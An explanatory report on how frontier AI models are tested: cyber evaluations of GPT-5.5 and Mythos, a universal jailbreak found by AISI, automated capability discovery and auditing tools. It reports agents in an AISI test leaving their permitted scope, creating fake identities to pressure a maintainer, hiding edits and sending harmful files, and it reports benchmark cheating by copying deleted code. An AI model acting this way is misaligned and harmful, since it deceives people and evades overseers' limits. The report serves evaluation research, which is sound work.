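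The model also completed a 32-step attack on one of AISI's cyber ranges, a simulated corporate network with no active defenders, in one of ten attempts. AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if it already had a way in.

AISI later published slightly different figures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests, UK AI Security Institute finds* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks and completed the network attack in two of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, averaged 68.6% and completed it in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, and three in ten with 7% to 65%.

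Two other outside testers also found GPT-5.5 stronger than earlier OpenAI models, but they disagreed about how much had changed. Irregular, a security company, reported that the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4, and that its average success rate rose from 9% to 26%. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, found that it beat earlier GPT models on hacking challenges and on a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. But when CAISI's experts tested the model by hand, they saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex. One possible reason is that a model can score higher on a benchmark by succeeding more often, even if it can't do anything new that an expert would notice.

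In its most open-ended test, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers, for days at a time under supervision. The model found credible memory errors and in some cases could partly control them, but it never produced a complete working attack. It had trouble deciding which leads deserved more work. OpenAI rated the model's cyber ability "High" and cited this test as evidence that it was below "Critical", the top level in its Preparedness Framework.

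### The safeguards and the missing retest

The public version of GPT-5.5 has several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful cyber requests. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity for a second AI monitor, which can block an answer. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts, and it gives vetted security professionals wider access.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on many different requests. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

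OpenAI's evidence for the fix comes from separate campaigns in which outside experts also tried to get past the cyber safeguards. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified from those campaigns. This is evidence that the safeguards stop attacks testers have already found. It is much weaker evidence about how long a skilled team would need to find a new one, which AISI had measured before the changes.

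Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no company should decide that alone. It conceded that the new safeguards might be robust and that account monitoring adds protection. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the tests overall "pretty thin" and doubted that they would catch a new dangerous ability. He relied more on people's reactions to the model, and proposed that every developer run every test that any developer runs.

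The importance of the missing retest depends on what a failed attack would have shown. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to calculate this. Let q₁ be the chance that a red team breaks weak safeguards and q₀ the chance that it breaks strong ones. If the team fails n independent times, the evidence favours strong safeguards by a factor of

((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))ⁿ

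With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single failure multiplies the odds that the safeguards are strong rather than weak by nine. If a risky model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to provide the same evidence. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.3. Benchmarks provide stronger evidence when harms are more common. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, 520 harmless answers would raise the odds by a factor of almost 14.

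A retest by AISI could therefore have been worth more than thousands of fixed prompts, but only if its experts usually fail against strong safeguards. If q₀ is 0.85, one failure gives a factor of just 1.5. Kaur invented these rates for illustration. To learn its real rates, a red team has to try its methods on models with known weaknesses.

OpenAI put more work into testing its next release, GPT-5.6. It reports that outside experts tried a range of approaches and that an automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard graphics chip. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests them again.

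### Levels of outside access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. It also proposes three overall levels that combine access to the model with information about it and time to evaluate it.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
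| AL1 | Send prompts, read the chain of thought, compare checkpoints, use versions trained without refusals and switch off safety filters | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, a list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it samples its words, and see the probabilities it gives each token and the filters' responses | Also how the developer ran its own tests, and the settings and tools of the released product | At least 20 working days |
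| AL3 | Also see and change the model's internal activity, fine-tune it towards any objective and examine the filters directly | Also detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 working days |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* links the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. In the experiments with deliberately hidden skills, fine-tuning sometimes recovered an ability that prompting missed, and testers can fine-tune only at AL2 and above. Greater access also increases the risks, because testers who see token probabilities can infer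 parts of a model's design, and a leak of filter thresholds would help attackers.

Developers have often allowed less time than proposed even for AL1. AISI and Apollo Research had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. From what OpenAI has disclosed, AISI's access to GPT-5.5 itself was closest to AL1. Deeper access would not have fixed the configuration problem, because AISI needed a working copy of the final safeguards and enough time to attack it. With a longer testing period, though, the developer may change the model so much before launch that the early results no longer apply.

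In September 2026 OpenAI promised to let outside groups test its models while it is still training and evaluating them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported that the company was talking to METR and Redwood Research but had not named a partner or set terms of access. Ten days before the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. The announcement said only that evaluators might come into the offices for the most sensitive work.

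Earlier access would give developers time to fix a weakness and let the same testers attack the fixed version. Keeping testers independent of developers is harder. Anthropic said that month that it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic itself wrote that such money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist.

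### Tests that reached real people

To find the most a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and give it the tools a human attacker would have. In July 2026, this setup led AI agents to target people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models worked on two cyber ranges with live internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope.

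In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and edited its earlier posts when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI found no real-world harm from these incidents, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

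Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs in total, about nine each. Nine runs without such an action are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, so AISI's data don't show that those models were safer than Mythos 5.

The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran, because AISI had deliberately connected it so that they could download tools. AISI attributes what they did there to the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, to a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The law firm Pinsent Masons, summarising AISI's technical report, adds that nobody had told the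 agents what they must not do online.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when a general security alert showed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Testers must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and they check that agents can solve a task by the intended route. AISI is also auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

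At first AISI could not tell whether the agents had believed they were in a fictional exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which AISI published in October, describes a replay of the scenario in which telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Success rates on the cyber ranges would not have revealed this behaviour, and AISI found it only because it investigated the alert and read the records of the runs.

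### Whether another team would get the same result

No published study seems to have had separate teams repeat the same red-teaming campaign on the same model, so the evidence on reproducibility is indirect. It concerns attack success rates, the share of attacks that a grader judges successful.

Red-teaming results can depend on how the model's outputs are graded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied eight grading methods to identical model outputs. The choice of grader and cutoff changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. Many of the reviewed papers had taken their success criteria from earlier datasets or tools without stating them. The experiment covered only two models and two kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

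Researchers also count success differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken some red-teaming results to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. If an attack works on 1% of tries, a team that tries each request once will report a success rate of 1%. A team that tests the same attack on the same model, but tries each request 50 times and counts it as a success if any try works, will report about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

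Individual findings are much easier to reproduce than whole campaigns. A developer can rerun a reported jailbreak to see whether it works, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6. AISI's six-hour figure is harder to check because it came from one team's search, and another team might have needed far more or less time.

A second team can reuse the first team's instructions to check whether the first results were due to luck, or change them to look for new problems. If it changes them, the two success rates are not comparable. Either way, the second team has to know what the organisers told the first. Feffer and colleagues (2026) ask organisers to publish their instructions with their results. If the exact words could help attackers, they ask organisers to describe the instructions' length, the risks they name, and any examples and definitions they contain instead.

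## Using one model to explore another: Automated Capability Discovery

In Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), one model invents tests, a second model takes them, and a program records the results as things the second model can or can't do. ACD needs much less direction than red-teaming, which usually starts with a list of harms. Even a program that writes its own red-teaming attacks needs someone to name the target harm. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) proposed ACD in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* as a way to find "unknown unknowns", the abilities and failures that benchmark makers don't think to test.

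### One task through the loop

ACD's design comes from open-ended search, in which a program is meant to keep producing new things instead of getting better at one goal. The program keeps an archive and adds a candidate only if it differs enough from what is already there. Earlier researchers used this approach to collect robot designs and training environments, and Lu and colleagues used it to collect tests for language models.

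Each entry in the archive is a task family, with a name, a description, the ability it measures and a short Python program. The program contains the data for two tasks, generates the instructions and scores each answer as pass or fail. When code can't check an answer, such as a short story, the program uses GPT-4o as a judge. The archive starts with trivial families, such as one where the model has to repeat "Hello, world!" and the program checks that the reply matches.

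In each round of ACD, a "scientist" model writes tests for a "subject" model. ACD gives the scientist the code of an earlier family of tests that the subject got right, along with summaries of several other families, and asks for a family that is "interestingly new". In the main experiment, GPT-4o played both roles. One family the scientist wrote tested changing a text in several steps. The subject had to reverse the word order of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise the first letter of each word and replace 'dog' with 'cat'.

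ACD tests each draft task family on the subject model and returns the result to the scientist model, which can revise the family up to five times. The scientist is prompted to look for bugs, unclear instructions and ways to pass without doing the task, and it can also make the task harder or easier.

ACD then checks whether the new task family is novel. It turns the family's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to find the five closest families in the archive. GPT-4o compares these with the new family and decides whether to keep it. The prompt tells GPT-4o to consider the topic, the difficulty and the subject model's success, among other things, so a failure on a familiar kind of task can count as new.

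The subject then makes five attempts, with a prompt that tells it to reason before answering, and passes if at least 60% succeed. ACD stores the task family as an ability if the subject passes and as a failure mode if it doesn't.

On the text task, GPT-4o answered "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The", and Lu and colleagues reported this as a surprising failure to carry out the last step, replacing "dog" with "cat". Most people would expect "Cat", but once GPT-4o has capitalised every word, the sentence contains "Dog" and no longer "dog". A computer program that replaced only the exact word "dog" would therefore return the same answer as GPT-4o. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a later paper on automated testing, warns that ambiguous prompts and wrong reference answers can be mistaken for model failures.

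### The map of GPT-4o

The run took 5,000 rounds and cost $450, or about 9 cents per proposal. The filter kept 1,330 families, at about 34 cents each, and a clustering program sorted them into 25 groups. GPT-4o passed all 41 tasks in the legal group, but only 70% of the logic and language puzzles and 55% of the advanced mathematics. These results date from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o several times, so they are now useful mainly as a test of the method.

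At the end of the run, about 20% of proposals still passed the filter, compared with an average of 27% over all 5,000 rounds. At a steady 20%, another 5,000 rounds would have added 1,000 families, so the search was far from complete. Researchers can sometimes use the rate of new finds to estimate how much a search has left to find, but here that rate depended on GPT-4o's judgment of what counted as new. A stricter checker would have made the search look closer to complete.

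Lu and colleagues repeated the search with other models in the two roles. GPT-4o remained the novelty checker throughout.

| Scientist | Subject | Families kept from 5,000 proposals | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 (27%) | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 1,395 (28%) | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-4o | 2,873 (57%) | 46 |

Changing the scientist made far more difference than changing the subject. Sonnet's tasks spanned most of the areas that GPT-4o's had and added more abstract and creative ones. When the researchers ran the GPT-4o search three times from different random starting points, for 500 rounds each, the maps looked much alike. They present this as an advantage, because the map can serve as a stable "capability signature" of a model. But another run with the same scientist will mostly search the same areas, and they recommend using several scientist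 models to broaden the search.

### What the scientist finds interesting

Sonnet's choices also show how much the search depends on the scientist's biases. Nine of its 46 groups have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling, and these groups contain 22% of the families it contributed. Nothing about GPT-4o, the model under test, explains this emphasis. ACD can't test a kind of task that the scientist never proposes, because the filter only chooses among the scientist's proposals.

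The filter has some support from *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), which compared several automatic measures of creativity with human ratings of machine-learning work. A model acting as judge agreed best with people, with a correlation of 0.73, ahead of measures based on embeddings alone. This supports ACD's practice of using embeddings to find the neighbours and a model to make the decision. But the study also found that novelty and usefulness were largely separate. GPT-5 explored solutions more novel than those of gold-medal human competitors, yet only 21% of its runs reached medal level. An archive that selects for novelty can likewise fill up with tasks that are not useful. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) nevertheless reuses the filter, with three neighbours instead of five, in a system that evolves tasks and models together.

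The best evidence that ACD can find things its scientist, GPT-4o, did not already know comes from Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and Meta released this version of Llama in July 2024, so the data can't have covered this version's weaknesses. GPT-4o still found that Llama got stuck in an endless loop on a logic puzzle and failed to rotate a 3×3 grid. Lu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people already knew small models fail in such ways.

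The researchers also looked for results that would surprise people. Online workers marked about 37% of the tasks as surprising, which was too many to be useful. A model asked to predict what people would find surprising picked trivial successes and overlooked striking failures. In the end the researchers chose the examples themselves and searched the web to check that GPT-4o had not memorised them.

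That check was not enough for one of their chosen successes, a variant of Einstein's riddle, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The main text describes a 17-clue version that the researchers could not find online. The riddle in the appendix has 15 clues and is the classic zebra puzzle, which the magazine *Life International* published in 1962. GPT-4o answered it correctly, but the answer was almost certainly in its training data.

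ACD can also miss abilities that its scientist does think to test. The subject gets one reply of up to 1,000 tokens, with no tools and no feedback, while AISI later gave agents 50 million tokens per attempt. The pass mark hides unreliable abilities as well. Suppose that a model can do a task on one try in five and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least three successes in five attempts is

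10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

so ACD would miss this ability 94% of the time. Lu and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting as a lightweight form of elicitation and suggest extending ACD to longer agent tasks. They also expect reasoning models to make better scientists.

### Grading by a model

An ability in the archive is only as good as the scoring behind it. To check the scoring, Lu and colleagues paid online workers who had used chatbots before to review tasks from the GPT-4o run. The workers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Agreement between the automatic scores and the workers' own verdicts had an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision P, the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, with recall R, the share of people's passes that the judge also passed:

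F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score favors a lenient judge when most answers are right. If people pass 75% of answers, a judge that passes everything has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.86. ACD's automatic scoring passed about 89% of the tasks in the archive, and it wrongly passed tasks more often than it wrongly failed them.

The automatic judge agreed reasonably well with the workers on most tasks, but less on those the workers called very difficult. The workers' pass rate fell steeply as tasks got harder, while the automatic pass rate hardly changed. One would expect this from a judge that can't tell a good answer to a hard question from a plausible one.

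Lu and colleagues rely on the idea that recognising a solution is often easier than producing one. This is true of a sudoku but less true of another of their selected successes, in which GPT-4o had to write a mathematical model of an imaginary cave. In the cave, glowing crystals feed algae, fish eat the algae and predators eat the fish. GPT-4o's equations have the crystals growing at one constant rate and decaying at another. Unless the two rates are equal, the crystals either multiply forever or vanish, so the only steady state is one in which everything is gone. GPT-4o listed five, including one in which all the species coexist. The answer is well organised and uses the right terms, and neither the judge nor the researchers who selected it seem to have noticed the error.

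The judge also rejected correct answers from GPT-4o, such as 490π/3 for the volume of a truncated cone, and 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. Lu and colleagues say such errors can come from fragile handling of the subject's replies. The volume task asked for every step, but ACD scores only the text after the word "Answer", so the judge would have received only the final result.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. The workers had at most two minutes per task and earned 25 cents for each. Two minutes is enough to judge a short story but hardly enough to check a proof or a cryptographic protocol, so on the hardest tasks the workers may have been wrong as often as the judge.

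Some of the published examples also seem to have mismatched instructions and answers. In one listed as a failure, Sonnet asked GPT-4o to build a cipher from colour words, but the answer uses animals. In two listed as successes, a question about the constructed language Lojban has an answer about a different language, Ithkuil, and a question about a fictional species called Resonants has an answer about Chromavores. Every family contains two tasks, so the paper most likely pairs the instructions for one with the answer to the other. If so, GPT-4o may never have failed the colour cipher.

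Lu and colleagues recommend using ACD to supplement existing tests, not replace them. They expect better judges, including agents that can check answers in several steps, to make it more reliable.

### Testing the tests

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts much more work into checking that its generated tests are sound. It writes tests for agents, including the files and software that an agent works with, and accepts a test only after three checks. First, a reference solution must pass the test and an agent that does nothing must fail it. Second, the scoring code is inspected for requirements that the agent could not know about. Third, a separate model looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. This model caught some invalid tests that had passed the first check.

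When an agent fails, *ProbeAgent* writes new tasks that keep the suspected cause and change the setting. For example, if an agent works out a total from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report, the new tasks might have it query a database and save the result in another format. If the agent makes the same mistake in at least two-thirds of three or more such tasks, the researchers attribute it to the agent rather than the original task. ACD has no such step. On the text task, this step could have shown whether GPT-4o skips final instructions or had only taken 'dog' literally.

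Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of models and scaffolds in 347 environments and collected 1,244 failures, which their system summarised in 536 descriptions. In one pattern, agents built on Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max kept researching until the run ended and never created the file they were supposed to deliver. Human reviewers accepted 90.0% of the descriptions the system had assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. They judged whether a description fitted, not whether the problem was already known. The search began with 14 benchmark tasks chosen because the agent had failed them, so it could find new kinds of failure but was not looking for unexpected abilities.

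### Automated auditors

Much other automated exploration looks for bad tendencies rather than abilities. One widely used tool for this is Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). An auditor model acts out a scenario for the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of the tested model's tool calls, and a judge model scores the transcript. The first release covered 14 models and 111 starting instructions, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed its development to an independent non-profit.

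People still do part of the searching. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) thought up risky situations, used Petri to simulate them and read the transcripts for serious misbehaviour. They then ran each chosen scenario 20 times per model. They had refined the scenarios against only some of the models, so they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean they had not found the version that would make it misbehave.

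An auditor's findings also depend on the material it is given. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, in this case cheating on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. In one pairing of auditor and target, records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark raised the target's average cheating score from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. Most of this effect remained when the researchers supplied only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, so a description of the idea apparently helped the auditor more than evidence about the target did. In another pairing, adding a real codebase to make the scenario more realistic cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither the benchmark material nor the codebase had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours in the study.

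As with the password-locked models, researchers can plant something in a model and count how often an auditor finds it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Anthropic, reports that one agent found a planted goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. If the agents had been independent and the right answer easy to recognise, four would have been enough (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%). If there were more than four, the improvement was smaller than this calculation predicts, either because the agents shared the same wrong ideas or because the pooling step discarded some right ones. *AuditBench* (2026) uses a similar design to compare auditing tools. An agent gets 25,000 tokens to investigate a model with a planted behaviour, then makes ten guesses. The researchers repeat this 16 times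 for each model and set of tools.

### A flaw that people had missed

The clearest new find of 2026 came from *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), which examined more than 63,000 actions that agents had already taken in three sets of tests. A model summarises each action, and a program places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights areas where one group, such as the runs of one model, is unusually common. A person then reads examples from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

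On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the benchmark makers deleted, the map highlighted a cluster of actions by MiniMax-M2.5, a model from a Chinese company. The agent was searching the project's saved history and copying the original code. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the maintainers removed the history and rescored the models, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. These scores are consistent with solving eight of 16 tasks before the change and three after. Four other models each lost two tasks, which chance may partly explain.

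By the researchers' measurements, someone checking MiniMax-M2.5's actions in random order would have found the first case of this flaw after reading about six, so it did not require a sophisticated search. The system helped much more on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. Finding the first case there took about 91 actions in random order and four in the system's order.

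A model judge might not have recognised the problem. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar trick on another coding benchmark, it called the trick "a routine investigation step" and recognised the cheating only after they gave it a report of the issue. Models do better when people tell them what to look for. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors had instructions describing four patterns of cheating, and human reviewers agreed with the verdict in all 15 reports they sampled.

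Comparing groups can also help with a new release. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) has one model compare the outputs of two others and propose how they differ, which an outside tester can do with ordinary access. This method can find only differences in the outputs, so it misses abilities that the chosen prompts don't bring out. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models' internal activity instead. It found features specific to one model, but its researchers regard these as leads that still need testing by other methods.

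## Several teams testing one model: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release to the public because of the model's skill at hacking. Three groups explored that skill in the spring. Anthropic's own red team looked for unknown flaws in widely used software, Britain's AISI had the model attack simulated computer networks, and organisations that maintain important software used it to search their own code under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations.

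Hacking takes two skills. A hacker has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and then develop an exploit, a working attack that uses it. The testers learned much more about how far Mythos Preview had advanced at developing exploits than at finding vulnerabilities.

### Anthropic's search for unknown bugs

Anthropic's older tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's red team turned to real software instead. A model that finds a bug nobody has reported can't have remembered it from its training data.

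The team put each program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked Mythos Preview, running in Claude Code, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test possible vulnerabilities, and wrote a report with a proof. To stop hundreds of copies from finding the same bug, the team told each one to focus on a different file. Claude had first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting bug, and the team started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy of the model checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

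One of the finds was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost just under $20,000 and also turned up several dozen lesser problems. Counting failed runs, as Irregular does in its measure of cost per success, finding a bug this serious cost much closer to $20,000 than to $50.

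With no human help after the first request, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gives an attacker on the internet full control of a server running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. It did less well against the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. After several thousand scans it had no working attack from outside the machine, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did combine two to four bugs at a time into attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a machine.

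Anthropic could also run its older models on the same tasks. It gave each model 50 groups of crashes from an old version of Firefox and asked for an exploit that worked in a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine without the usual outer defences. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred earlier attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 181 of 250 attempts and partly in another 29.

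Anthropic found that almost all of these 181 successes used the same two bugs, even when the runs started from different crashes. The company then repeated the test without those bugs. *Section 3*, an online summary of the charts in Anthropic's system card, shows that the share of full successes fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, although the model still made at least partial progress about as often as before. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better without the two bugs. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had recognised them as promising but wasted its attempts on them, and that it explored more widely once they were gone.

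### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with models from several companies on the same tasks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. These are security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete a task at this level before April 2025. In a later comparison with GPT-5.5, AISI reported a 68.6% success rate for Mythos Preview, so a gap of a few points between two models on these tasks is weak evidence that one is better.

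A puzzle of this kind tests one skill at a time, so AISI built two cyber ranges to test a whole attack. The first, The Last Ones, which AISI also used for GPT-5.5, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

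Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so the results probably understate what it could do with more. But the test was easier than a real attack, because the network had no defenders or defensive software and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

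Mythos Preview did not finish the second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

Anthropic's system card describes tests by unnamed outside partners, including an attack on a corporate network that no earlier model had completed and an unsolved range with industrial equipment. These are almost certainly AISI's tests, so treating the two documents as independent evidence would count the same runs twice. The card adds one result that AISI's post leaves out, from a harder test in which the model found no new way to escape from a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

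### A newer checkpoint under the same name

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of the model, still called Mythos Preview. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview. AISI's first results came from an early internal checkpoint, but the Project Glasswing organisations had a much stronger version from 7 April, the day of the announcement. AISI's April report was therefore already out of date for the people using the model. METR's estimate that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours also came from an early version. According to Epoch AI, some commentators thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5 partly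 because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint, which was about as good.

The results on The Last Ones alone do not show that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions had the same chance of success and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time by luck. The success on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation, and so do the other benchmarks that Epoch AI collected.

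The published figure for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones also kept changing. It had already risen from one success in ten attempts to two, and AISI reported three in its May post. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know how uncertain it was.

AISI's April report found that Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower. In May the first finding still held, and more strongly, but the second did not. Anthropic's system card had used the Cooling Tower failure as a limit on how large the improvement over earlier models could be, and within weeks that limit no longer applied. Successes before release are usually a good guide to what the released model can do, but failures apply to one checkpoint at one budget, so testers need to repeat failed tests on the version that people will use. Repeating the test was worthwhile here because the model had changed, whereas a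 rerun on the early checkpoint would only have made the first estimate more precise.

Some of AISI's other tests were almost too easy to be useful. Its set of shorter cyber tasks includes six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI keeps that low limit because, without it, the models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. AISI had also shortened its estimate of how long that horizon takes to double, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

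### What the partners saw in their own code

The partners knew their own software and could follow a bug from its discovery to its repair. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The company had built a scaffold in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a bug in a given file and wrote a test to prove the bug was real. When Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it put the new model in the same scaffold and found 271 security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150. It rated 180 of them high severity, and some of the bugs it published were 15 or 20 years old.

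Mozilla could also see where the model failed. A few years earlier, outside researchers had found several ways to break out of the browser's sandbox by tampering with basic JavaScript objects. Mozilla responded by locking these objects instead of fixing each case. In the logs of the new search, its engineers saw many attempts to use the same route that this change had blocked. A tester who didn't know about the change might have concluded that the model was bad at this kind of attack.

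Other partners reported similar gains. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, used the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the whole program, reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

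The gain was much smaller for curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers had already scanned its code with several AI tools. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

### The model or the effort

A company may find more bugs because it has a better tool or because it searches more, and Project Glasswing changed both at once. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked published 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI concluded that the rise could reflect a surge in spending.

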